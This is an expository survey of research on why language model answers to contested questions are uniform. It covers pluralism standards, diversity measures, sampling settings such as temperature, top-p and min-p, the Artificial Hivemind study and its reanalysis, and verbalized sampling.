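# Methods for making language model answers to contested questions less uniform

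## Why models give similar answers, and what more diverse answers would be

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models further trained to answer questions and follow instructions, and people ask them about contested topics such as euthanasia and immigration. A model asked the same contested question many times tends to give the same few answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models trained independently of one another also give similar answers. Researchers call this homogeneity. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, argues that it should be a central concern of AI safety because a loss of diversity harms minorities and leaves everyone else worse off too.

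Researchers have tried to make answers less uniform by changing the sampling settings, the prompt, the language of the question, the sources given to the model, and the model's training. Any of these changes can increase one kind of variety without affecting another. They can also unintentionally change which side an answer takes or how firmly. Judging these methods requires some idea of why the answers are similar and what a better range of answers would look like.

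### How a model draws an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

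For any question, a model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and each reply is one draw from it. If the answers that amount to "yes" have a combined probability of 97%, about 97 of every 100 people who ask will get a yes, however much the wording varies.

Training shapes this distribution in two phases. The first produces a base model, which learns only to predict text. It is rewarded for giving each continuation the same probability it has in the data, so if internet users have answered a question in several ways, the model should reproduce roughly their proportions. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to expect base models to mirror a population. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The model imitates example answers, and in preference training it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model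 has marked the better one.

Preference training inherently favours the majority view. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers on one side of a question and 40% prefer the other. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent* that the usual training objectives implicitly reward a model for putting all its probability on the 60% side. Raters also prefer typical, familiar-sounding text, which narrows the distribution of answers further.

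Post-training moved three models' answers further from those of US survey respondents. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the models' answer probabilities and the respondents' answers, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. It rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tracked the loss of variety in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Two versions went through the same three stages on different data, and both ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety in meaning. The version that began by imitating the outputs of two other models lost 62% at that stage. The version with broader data lost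 38% there and another 23% in preference training. Models that skipped both imitation and preference training kept 93% of the variety, but they solved at most 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the better of the two full versions.

Going back to base models would have drawbacks. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction training made models worse at matching target distributions, but also that base models put only about half their probability on valid answers. Post-training also doesn't erase what a model has learned about public opinion. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), post-trained models are better than base models at estimating how opinion divides, but worse at producing answers as varied as those of the people concerned. The paper suggests that this is because post-training reduces the many characters a base model can write as to a single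 assistant character, which then imitates everyone else. A simple loss of randomness might produce the same result, and the paper does not settle which explanation is right.

### Contested and settled questions

Varied answers are not useful for a question like the boiling point of water. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be verified conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people of all backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Under these definitions, a contested question has several reasonable answers and no correct one. But large parts of a population can believe something that the evidence has refuted, so popularity alone should not make an answer reasonable. It is safer to call a question contested only where informed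 people disagree, because their values differ or because the evidence is inconclusive.

Jain and colleagues show that a method that ignores this distinction can produce wrong answers. They sorted requests into eight types and defined what counts as a different answer for each. Answers to a mathematics problem, for example, may differ in method but not in result, while answers to a request for advice or an opinion should differ in the views they express. They then drew five answers to each of 300 prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions with one correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, a general instruction to give different answers produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When the instruction specified what should differ for that type of request, the models gave a single answer to these questions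 and still varied more on requests for opinions.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, adds that one question can call for both consistency and variety. Answers about managing severe chronic pain should always give the same facts about drug interactions and refuse to suggest dangerous doses, but they should also offer a range of treatments to consider. Contested questions often need the same mix. Answers about whether a city should close more streets to cars can vary with priorities, but the number of people hit by cars there last year should stay the same. A method that made the casualty figures vary along with the opinions would raise diversity on most measures but make the answers worse.

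### Three kinds of pluralism

The question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets comes from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani (2026). Suppose that 60% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 10% want to keep the present access for cars, and that informed people defend each view. Suppose also that a model argues for broad expansion every time it is asked. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three standards that such a model might have to meet, and each requires a different fix.

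Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. It requires an answer to set out all the reasonable views, so the model would have to present broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and present access in a single reply. Wu and Bodhwani measure success with two fractions. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear in the output, and validity is the share of views in the output that people hold or can defend. The one-sided model has a coverage of one third and a validity of 1. If it listed all three views and added two that nobody holds, coverage would rise to 1 and validity would fall to three fifths. OvertonBench, a benchmark from this line of work, bases its set of views on human judgments for that reason.

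Steerable pluralism requires a model to adopt a given perspective faithfully when asked. If told to answer as a shopkeeper who wants to keep the present access, it should argue for that as such a shopkeeper would. A change in the answer isn't enough to show that the model has done this. Wu and Bodhwani insist that the answer must move towards what independent evidence shows those people think, since a model can respond to a label by exaggerating a stereotype.

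Distributional pluralism requires a model's repeated answers to match the spread of views in a population. Out of 100 replies, about 60 should favour broad expansion, 30 exemptions and 10 present access. The standard cannot be applied until someone specifies the population, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that nobody knows which one to use for a general assistant. A model can also match the whole population while misrepresenting groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size support an option at 80% and 20%, but a model assigns them 20% and 80%. Its overall figure of 50% is correct even though it has reversed the two groups.

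Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict, as the street example shows. If the model gives everyone the same balanced survey of the three views, it satisfies Overton pluralism. But no resident in the example answers with a survey, so the replies don't match the distribution of public opinion at all. If the model instead matches the 60/30/10 split, with one view per reply, six in ten people who ask will read only the case for broad expansion, and someone who asks five times still has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of never seeing the case for present access. Sorensen and colleagues allow a set of replies to satisfy the Overton standard jointly, but that is little help to someone who reads only one of them.

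Steerability is independent of the other two standards. A model can fail both by arguing for broad expansion by default and still write an excellent case for present access on request. Its users would have to know that the other views exist and think to ask for them. Conversely, a model that keeps to 60/30/10 whatever perspective the user requests is distributionally faithful but cannot be steered.

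The standards also differ in how they treat unpopular and indefensible views. If the 10% relied on a refuted claim, an Overton answer could leave it out, while a strict distributional model would repeat it to one person in ten. But an Overton answer that gives three views equal space can create false balance by suggesting that they have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that models in 2024 did this poorly.

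### Whether the variety has gone or moved

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, objected that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from post-trained models combining in one answer the useful content that base models spread across several. When a base model is asked what to take for a cold, one sample recommends a painkiller, another recommends a hot bath and rest, another warns against antibiotics, and another is a fragment of computer code. The post-trained model writes one long answer, much the same each time, that includes the painkiller, the rest and the warning but leaves out the code. Its answers vary less from sample to sample, but a reader who asks only once may get more variety.

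They tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from internet forums. On the controversial questions, post-trained answers were eleven times as long as base answers and overlapped more in vocabulary (0.36 against 0.17, where 1 means the same set of words). On the open-ended questions, they checked whether post-training had removed anything useful. They looked for content in base answers that the post-trained answer lacked, and had GPT-4 rate how helpful those base answers were. The base answers with the most missing content tended to be rated less helpful. GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Base answers mostly took one side, while post-trained answers shifted markedly towards "both" and were more consistent from one sample to the next.

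This is good evidence that a fall in variety across samples does not by itself prove a loss of views. A model can be uniform by arguing the same side every time, as in the street example, or by giving the same survey of views every time. Measuring only the similarity between answers does not distinguish the two.

The evidence that nothing of value was lost is weaker. A label of "both" does not show how much space each side got, and a scheme of yes, no and both has no category for a third position such as expansion with exemptions. A post-trained model judged helpfulness, and it may well favour answers that resemble those of post-trained models. Lake and colleagues restrict their claim to two English datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they note that their analysis does not cover views absent from the base model. Some of their questions are not contested in the sense used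 here, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where "both" would be a defect. *Emulate or Estimate?* cites a 2026 finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that post-trained models still underrepresent the spread of human viewpoints on open subjective questions.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to measure how much of the loss of variety comes only from models giving fewer wrong answers, using tasks where a program can check the answers. They compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained after they removed the wrong answers, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. On one programming test, the figure was under 10%. They conclude that both sides of the dispute are partly right, to degrees that depend on the task. The method does not work for contested questions,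 because there is no correct answer to filter by and someone has to decide which of the missing views were worth having.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of diversity group answers into clusters, one for each distinct position. The number of clusters shows how many positions appeared, but it gives a view that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared ninety times. Entropy also accounts for the clusters' sizes. It is the sum of −p ln p over all clusters, where p is the share of answers in a cluster and ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when all answers fall in one cluster and highest when they are spread evenly across the clusters.

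Entropy is hard to interpret directly, so researchers often raise e to the power of the entropy, which gives the effective number of distinct answers. An effective number of 2 means as much variety as two equally common answers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) borrow this measure from ecology, where it describes species diversity, because a model that scores twice as high is, in a plain sense, twice as diverse.

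The table below gives the measures for the street question. The last column is the share of answers that would have to change to match the public's 60/30/10 split.

| Repeated answers (broad / exemptions / present access) | Clusters | Entropy | Effective number | Distance from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 3 | 0.39 | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.10 |
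| 60 / 30 / 10 | 3 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Even thirds | 3 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.27 |
| The same survey of all three views every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The one-sided model and the model that always surveys all three views get the same scores for clusters, entropy and effective number. The even split has the highest entropy, but it is further from public opinion than the 60/40/0 model, which never expresses the present access view. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a small distance can hide the disappearance of a minority view, so they recommend reporting separately whether any answer has dropped to zero.

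All these figures require the answers to be sorted first, which is slow for people and error-prone for machines. Many studies therefore use text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. Texts about similar things point in similar directions, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of these directions. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Averaging the similarity over all pairs of answers gives a score for the whole set. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) describes, among other measures, the Vendi score, which computes an effective number from the table of similarities. This number ranges from 1, for identical texts, to the number of texts.

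Embeddings capture topic much better than stance. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" lowered the similarity to 0.805, so contradicting the statement reduced similarity less than changing its subject. For two texts with a similarity of 0.94, the Vendi formula gives an effective number of 1.14 answers, even if the texts contradict each other. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats arguments for and against the same claim as the hard case for search, because they share so many words. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) tried embedding distance as a measure of how far opinions differed and discarded it as too sensitive to wording.

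Wording can also vary while the opinion stays the same. "Close more streets, they save lives" and "The council ought to extend the scheme on safety grounds" share almost no words but express the same view. The way a model samples its answers makes this more likely. Most of the choices in a long reply are between near-synonyms, phrasings and ways of ordering the points, and the probabilities for these stay spread out, while the few choices that determine the stance may be almost certain. In the Olmo 3 experiments, the effective number of distinct answers among sixteen fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 after post-training, while variety of vocabulary held steady or rose. In story writing, one version's vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

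Better measures of diversity compare what the texts assert. Wright and colleagues broke 1.7 million responses from 27 models into single claims and put two claims in the same cluster only if each followed from the other, which keeps a statement apart from its denial. Most models looked about equally uniform when measured by embedding similarity, with little change over the years, but the clusters showed that diversity had risen in most model families. OpenAI's GPT-5 had more than five times the effective number of clusters of its predecessor, GPT-4o, though the top results of a web search were still more diverse than any model's responses.

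Even so, different claims can all support the same stance. A model could produce hundreds of distinct claims about car-free streets, on air quality, shop takings, noise and ambulance routes, that all support broad expansion. To detect this, a human or machine judge has to read each answer and identify which side it takes. Machine judges make mistakes. Those that Jain and colleagues used to decide whether two answers really differed agreed with human annotators 79% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

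## Sampling settings and the Artificial Hivemind study

The simplest way to vary a model's answers is to change how the software draws each token. The model still computes the same probabilities, but the software adjusts them before the draw. Developers who call a model from their own programs can often choose these adjustments, but people who use a chat product usually cannot.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

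Suppose a model has reached the token that determines its position on a contested question. It gives "support" a probability of 0.90, "oppose" 0.07 and "it depends" 0.03.

The temperature, T, makes this distribution flatter or sharper. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(token) = p(token)^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

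A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 2 the exponent is one half, so the software takes square roots, which are 0.949, 0.265 and 0.173. Dividing these by their sum, 1.386, gives about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. At 0.5 the software squares the probabilities instead, which pushes "support" above 0.99. A very high temperature brings the options close to equal shares, but no temperature changes their order.

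Flattening also favours tokens that make no sense at that point in the text. Suppose that 100,000 unsuitable tokens share a total probability of 0.001, spread evenly. At a temperature of 1, one of them is drawn about once in a thousand draws. At a temperature of 2, each has a weight equal to the square root of its probability of 0.00000001, which is 0.0001. Their combined weight is 10, against 1.386 for the three real answers, so about 88% of draws produce nonsense. An even spread over so many tokens is the worst case, but it shows why text becomes incoherent at high temperatures.

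Top-p and min-p limit this damage by deleting unlikely tokens. Top-p comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The software goes down the list of tokens from the most likely, stops as soon as their probabilities add up to at least p, and deletes the rest. With p at 0.9, "support" reaches the total alone, so the model gives that answer every time. Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), compares each token with the most likely one and keeps it only if

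p(token) ≥ m × p(most likely token)

where m is a number the developer chooses. With m at 0.1 the threshold is 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09, and both minority answers fall below it.

| Setting | Support | Oppose | It depends | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 1.47 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 1.05 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.684 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 2.31 |
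| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Temperature 1, min-p 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 2, then min-p 0.1 | 0.684 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 2.31 |
| Min-p 0.1, then temperature 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows use the same numbers but apply the temperature and the cut in opposite orders. If the software flattens the distribution first, min-p keeps all three answers and still removes the 100,000 unsuitable tokens, most of which top-p at 0.9 would let through. That is the argument for min-p. If the software makes the cut first, nothing is left for the temperature to flatten. Both orders are in use. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes top-p with the cut first. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, report that min-p's developers applied temperature after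 the cut in one experiment and before it in the next.

### Why the wording changes more than the position

A model makes hundreds of random draws to write a long reply, and the sampling settings apply equally to all of them. If a reply has 50 places where two synonyms are equally likely, it can be worded in about a quadrillion ways, even when nine in ten replies still give the answer "support".

Post-training narrows the choices most at the start of a reply, where a model often takes a side. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. Base models usually had two to five times as many as post-trained models, and at the start of the text the gap was often nearly tenfold. Post-trained models have so few candidates there that sampling settings have little to delete or promote. The choices also narrowed as a text went on.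 Replacing part of a model's text with random tokens sharply widened the range of next tokens, which shrank again as the model resumed writing.

Temperature has more effect when the whole answer is a single word or name. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024) asked six models ten times each to list three influential people of the nineteenth century. On average, a model's 30 names included 4.3 different people at a temperature of 0.3 and 7.8 at a temperature of 1. The numbers of different television series and cities also roughly doubled. But a temperature of 0.3 itself narrows the answers (it would raise the 0.90 for "support" to 0.9998), so going from 0.3 to 1 restores variety the model already had.

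Multiple-choice surveys work the same way, since the answer is one token. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), higher temperatures made models' survey answers more varied and closer to the population's. At low temperatures, the models nearly always gave the same answer to several of the questions. The share of invalid answers limited how high the temperature could be set, and the experimenters settled on 0.9.

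Raising the temperature brings a model closer to the public when it ranks the options in the right order but gives the first too much probability. If the public divides 60/30/10 on the question above, a temperature of 2 reduces the model's distance from the public from 0.30 to 0.11. If the public divides 30/60/10, no temperature will put "oppose" first, because changing the temperature doesn't reorder the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preference ranking of 15 countries was almost the same at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 as at 1, with countries moving by at most about half a place on average.

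Added randomness can also make a model harder to steer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) had models answer political questions as different personas, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Higher temperatures spread each persona's probabilities over more answer options but shrank the differences between personas, which weakened steerable pluralism. This is mathematically likely, because raising the temperature pulls every persona's answers towards the same even split.

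The evidence for long answers is thinner. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long arguments per question at a temperature of 0.9 and inferred the model's ranking of values from each. The rankings stayed fairly stable while the arguments varied in other ways, and the rankings agreed more after post-training than before it.

### Calibration as the bottleneck

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that no cut-off rule based on the ranking of tokens can do well at keeping good answers, because the fault lies in the probabilities the model computes. They scored 14 models on validity, which they define as the total probability of acceptable answers, and on diversity, which is the effective number of different acceptable answers divided by the number that exist. If the three positions above are the only acceptable ones, the model's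 diversity is 1.47 ÷ 3 = 0.49 at a temperature of 1, and 0.77 at a temperature of 2.

They describe two faults. In poor order calibration, the model ranks some senseless tokens above sensible ones, so a cut-off strict enough to exclude the senseless tokens also excludes some sensible ones. In poor shape calibration, the model puts far too much probability on a few of the sensible tokens.

To measure how well a model ranks possible next tokens, the researchers stopped it partway through an answer, tried tokens from all along its ranked list, let it complete the text after each, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Sensible and senseless tokens were mixed far down the list. Larger models were only slightly better at separating them.

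The losses multiply over a text. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten points, only about 11% of the good texts remain reachable. One experiment restricted the sampler to tokens that the judge had accepted, but only for the first two tokens of the answer. This raised the embedding diversity score to 0.40, compared with 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p at their best settings. The standard deviations across cases were large (0.12 to 0.15), but the result suggests that models can produce usable openings that ordinary sampling rarely reaches.

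A poorly shaped probability distribution causes problems even when the tokens are ranked perfectly. When asked to name a random US state, a model ranked the valid tokens at the top, so a cut-off set using only the number of valid tokens could reach full validity and full diversity. Top-p and min-p could not, because neither a fixed total probability nor a fixed ratio to the top token's probability marks the point where the valid tokens end.

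Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit for the case where probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. As validity approaches 100%, diversity can be at most 1/2^m, where m is the number of points at which more than one token is valid. A distribution sharp enough to exclude all invalid tokens puts nearly all the probability on one token, even when others are valid, so it loses at least half the possibilities at each of these points.

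Their tasks were open-ended writing, random digits and state names, so applying the results to contested questions is an inference. A plain "oppose" probably ranks well above nonsense, as the state names did, and in that case the obstacle is the shape of the distribution. A temperature of 2 with a suitable cut-off could make that answer more common. Qualified positions are harder to reach because they depend on several unlikely choices in a row. A model that has to choose a 7% option twice to reach "close the streets, but exempt residents and deliveries" will do so in about one reply in 200.

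They also treat all valid answers as equally desirable, which is right for random digits but not for opinions. On a contested question, this standard would reward an even split among the positions, regardless of how much support each has.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did the best-known study of uniform answers, *Artificial Hivemind*. They began with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chat assistants, and used GPT-4o to pick out about 26,000 English requests that allow many good answers. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model, at top-p 0.9 and temperature 1. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

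One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests, drawn at random, had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some of these answers shared whole phrases, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the identical motto for a self-help page. Paraphrasing the request made little difference. In a test of 42 models, answers to one wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to paraphrases of it.

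Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models to each request and selected the 50 most similar. These came from about eight different models on average. If the models' answers were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one model. In their most quoted example, a request for a metaphor about time, they reported that the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

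"Artificial Hivemind" describes its sampling settings as highly random, but top-p at 0.9 can remove up to a tenth of the probability at every token. In the example above, it removes both minority answers. Some of the uniformity in the study may therefore come from this setting.

In their second test, Jiang and colleagues removed the top-p limit and used min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. They concluded that the remedy must come from training. They added that min-p works less well for questions with one right answer, and that relying on sampling settings leaves users to find the right values.

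"Artificial Hivemind" offers some evidence on how training might make answers more uniform. The study compared 25 human ratings of each of several hundred answers with scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during preference training. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when people rated answers about equally or disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training on those scores will lead the language model to favour that answer. This evidence does not test any remedy.

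### What to compare the similarity with

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to judge against 0.1 because the two figures come from different situations. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked for a fairer comparison. They obtained the original answers of 43 of the models from Jiang and colleagues and collected new answers from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

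They asked how similar two answers to the same request are when the answers express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 of those requests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by their main idea. The table shows the results alongside those of the min-p test.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
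|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the min-p test by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61.2% |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, by Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs that differ in content pass the similarity threshold of 0.8. The original pairs pass it 1.9 times as often by one method and 3.1 times as often by the other. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it appeared. Their comparison may understate the convergence because it uses only answers from models. If all models share a style, that style also raises the similarity of answers with different ideas.

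The similarity score also only weakly indicates whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the score is higher for the pair that does about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. The clusters had appeared in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, but when Schaeffer and colleagues made such a plot of the shared answers, it captured less than a fifth of the variation. Claude then labelled what each answer compared time to. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. Of the newer models' answers, 80.5% used a river, and the rest were spread across 36 other comparisons.

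This correction does not make the models look more varied. Most of the tail comes from five of the newer models, which often replied with a list of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Lake and colleagues described the same pattern in answers to controversial questions, where the variety is within each reply rather than between replies. The newer models' answers also had an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, in line with the original figure, so the problem persisted in the newer generation. Time was an extreme example, though, with the most similar answers within each model of the twelve topics (0.854), compared with 0.741 for food, which had the least similar.

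Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps most would do so if given the same request. Without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models have collapsed onto one metaphor or reproduced a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

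Shur-Ofry and colleagues did include a small human comparison. They posted their three questions on the social network X and took the first ten replies to each. Ten people named 25 different nineteenth-century figures in 28 attempts, far more than any of the models did on average. But the replies were public, so people could avoid names that others had already given, and the followers of one academic's account are not representative of the public. The study also compared ten people with one model asked ten times. This shows the variety a user loses when a model replaces many people, but one person asked ten times might also repeat favourites.

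### Whether the remedy must come from training

Schaeffer and colleagues reject the conclusion that only training can help. The failure of one sampling method, min-p, is weak evidence about other sampling methods and no evidence about prompts. Jiang and colleagues also did not test any change to training, and min-p may not raise diversity in the first place.

The last objection rests on the earlier paper about min-p, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, in which Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. The developers had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, which made up a third of the total. After correction for the number of tests, min-p had a significant advantage over the other samplers in only one of twelve comparisons, which concerned quality, not diversity. In a second set of ratings, min-p did better than the others only under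 conditions where every method scored below its best.

This makes the min-p test less informative, but it remains somewhat useful. The test also doubled the temperature, and most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. That is evidence about high-temperature sampling with a cut-off, whether or not min-p is better than other cut-offs. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the software applied the temperature before or after the cut-off.

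To show that a cheap remedy can work, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways:

- They asked for a "creative" metaphor.
- They asked for an original and memorable one that avoids clichés.
- They asked the model to draw on an unexpected domain, with credit for originality.
- They told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.
- They told it to consider what most language models would write, and then do something else.

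Each of the five wordings was tested on 12 topics and 15 models. All five made the embeddings of the answers more varied on average, both within each model and in the pool of all answers. The poet prompt had the largest effect, lowering the average similarity in the pool from about 0.66 to 0.56. Its answers were about a quarter shorter than before, so extra length does not explain the added variety.

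The new wordings had a weaker effect on differences between models. Four of the five put the models' typical answers slightly closer together, by one measure, than the original request did. Each model's answers ranged more widely, but the models seem to have moved in similar directions. Another measure, which counts the directions in which the typical answers differ, rose.

Claude also sorted the answers by idea for the original request, the poet prompt and the instruction to avoid the usual choice. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase is not statistically significant. The share of answers that fitted no category rose from 20% to around 40%.

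The method counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 labelled answers expressed it, so the unclassified answers could be rare new ideas or oddities. The rewordings clearly made the usual metaphor less dominant, but it is still unknown whether they added ideas or whether the answers were any good.

### What carries over to contested questions

Most of this evidence concerns creative requests. Jiang and colleagues labelled 58% of the requests in their collection as creative writing, 2.5% as controversial and 2.3% as value-laden. A request could have several labels. The published examples include birthday messages, advertisements and a 30-word essay on global warming. The reanalysis used the same collection and added metaphors. Neither study measured which side an answer took.

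A fair comparison matters even more for opinions. Embeddings barely separate a statement from its denial, so a similarity threshold of 0.8 could count an argument for car-free streets and an argument against them as convergence. The right comparison is between answers that take different sides of the same question. If the sides are labeled, researchers can count the answers on each side.

A human baseline is easier to find for many contested questions than for metaphors, because opinion surveys report how people divide on them. But these surveys offer fixed options, so they cannot show the range of arguments and qualified positions people would give in their own words. To measure that range, researchers would need people's written answers to the same questions, and some assurance that people, not language models, wrote them.

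The rewordings transfer least well to contested questions. Asking for an unusual metaphor does no harm, but telling the model to avoid the usual answer on a contested question may steer it away from the best-supported position. If the model above never answered "support" and kept the other two answers in proportion, it would answer "oppose" 70% of the time and "it depends" 30%. The effective number of answers would rise from 1.47 to 1.84, even though the majority position would be gone.

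## Verbalized sampling: asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Verbalized Sampling*. They attribute much of the repetition in post-trained models' answers to the people who rate answers for preference training, and argue that prompting in this way can avoid it.

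### Typicality bias

Typicality bias is a preference for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to believe text that is easy to read. If raters share these tendencies, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good answers, and preference training will pass that preference on to the model.

Zhang and colleagues write the score that an answer earns in training as

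r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and r_true is the answer's real quality. The base model gives the answer with probability π_ref(y | x), which is a proxy for familiarity because a base model gives high probabilities to text that resembles what people usually write. The weight α is how much raters reward familiarity, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to a question.

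To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that raters had scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from the base model GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical.

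Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear and complete answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, so α may partly measure quality as well as familiarity.

### From the bias to repeated answers

Preference training usually balances two aims. It raises the expected score, and it penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a number β setting the size of the penalty. The distribution that strikes the best balance has a known form:

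π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to 1. Putting the score from above into this formula turns the familiarity term into a power of π_ref:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The noise term cancels in the rescaling because it is the same for all answers. If the answers are also equally good, the quality term cancels too, and the trained model's distribution is the base model's raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution as a temperature below 1 does, but over whole answers instead of single tokens.

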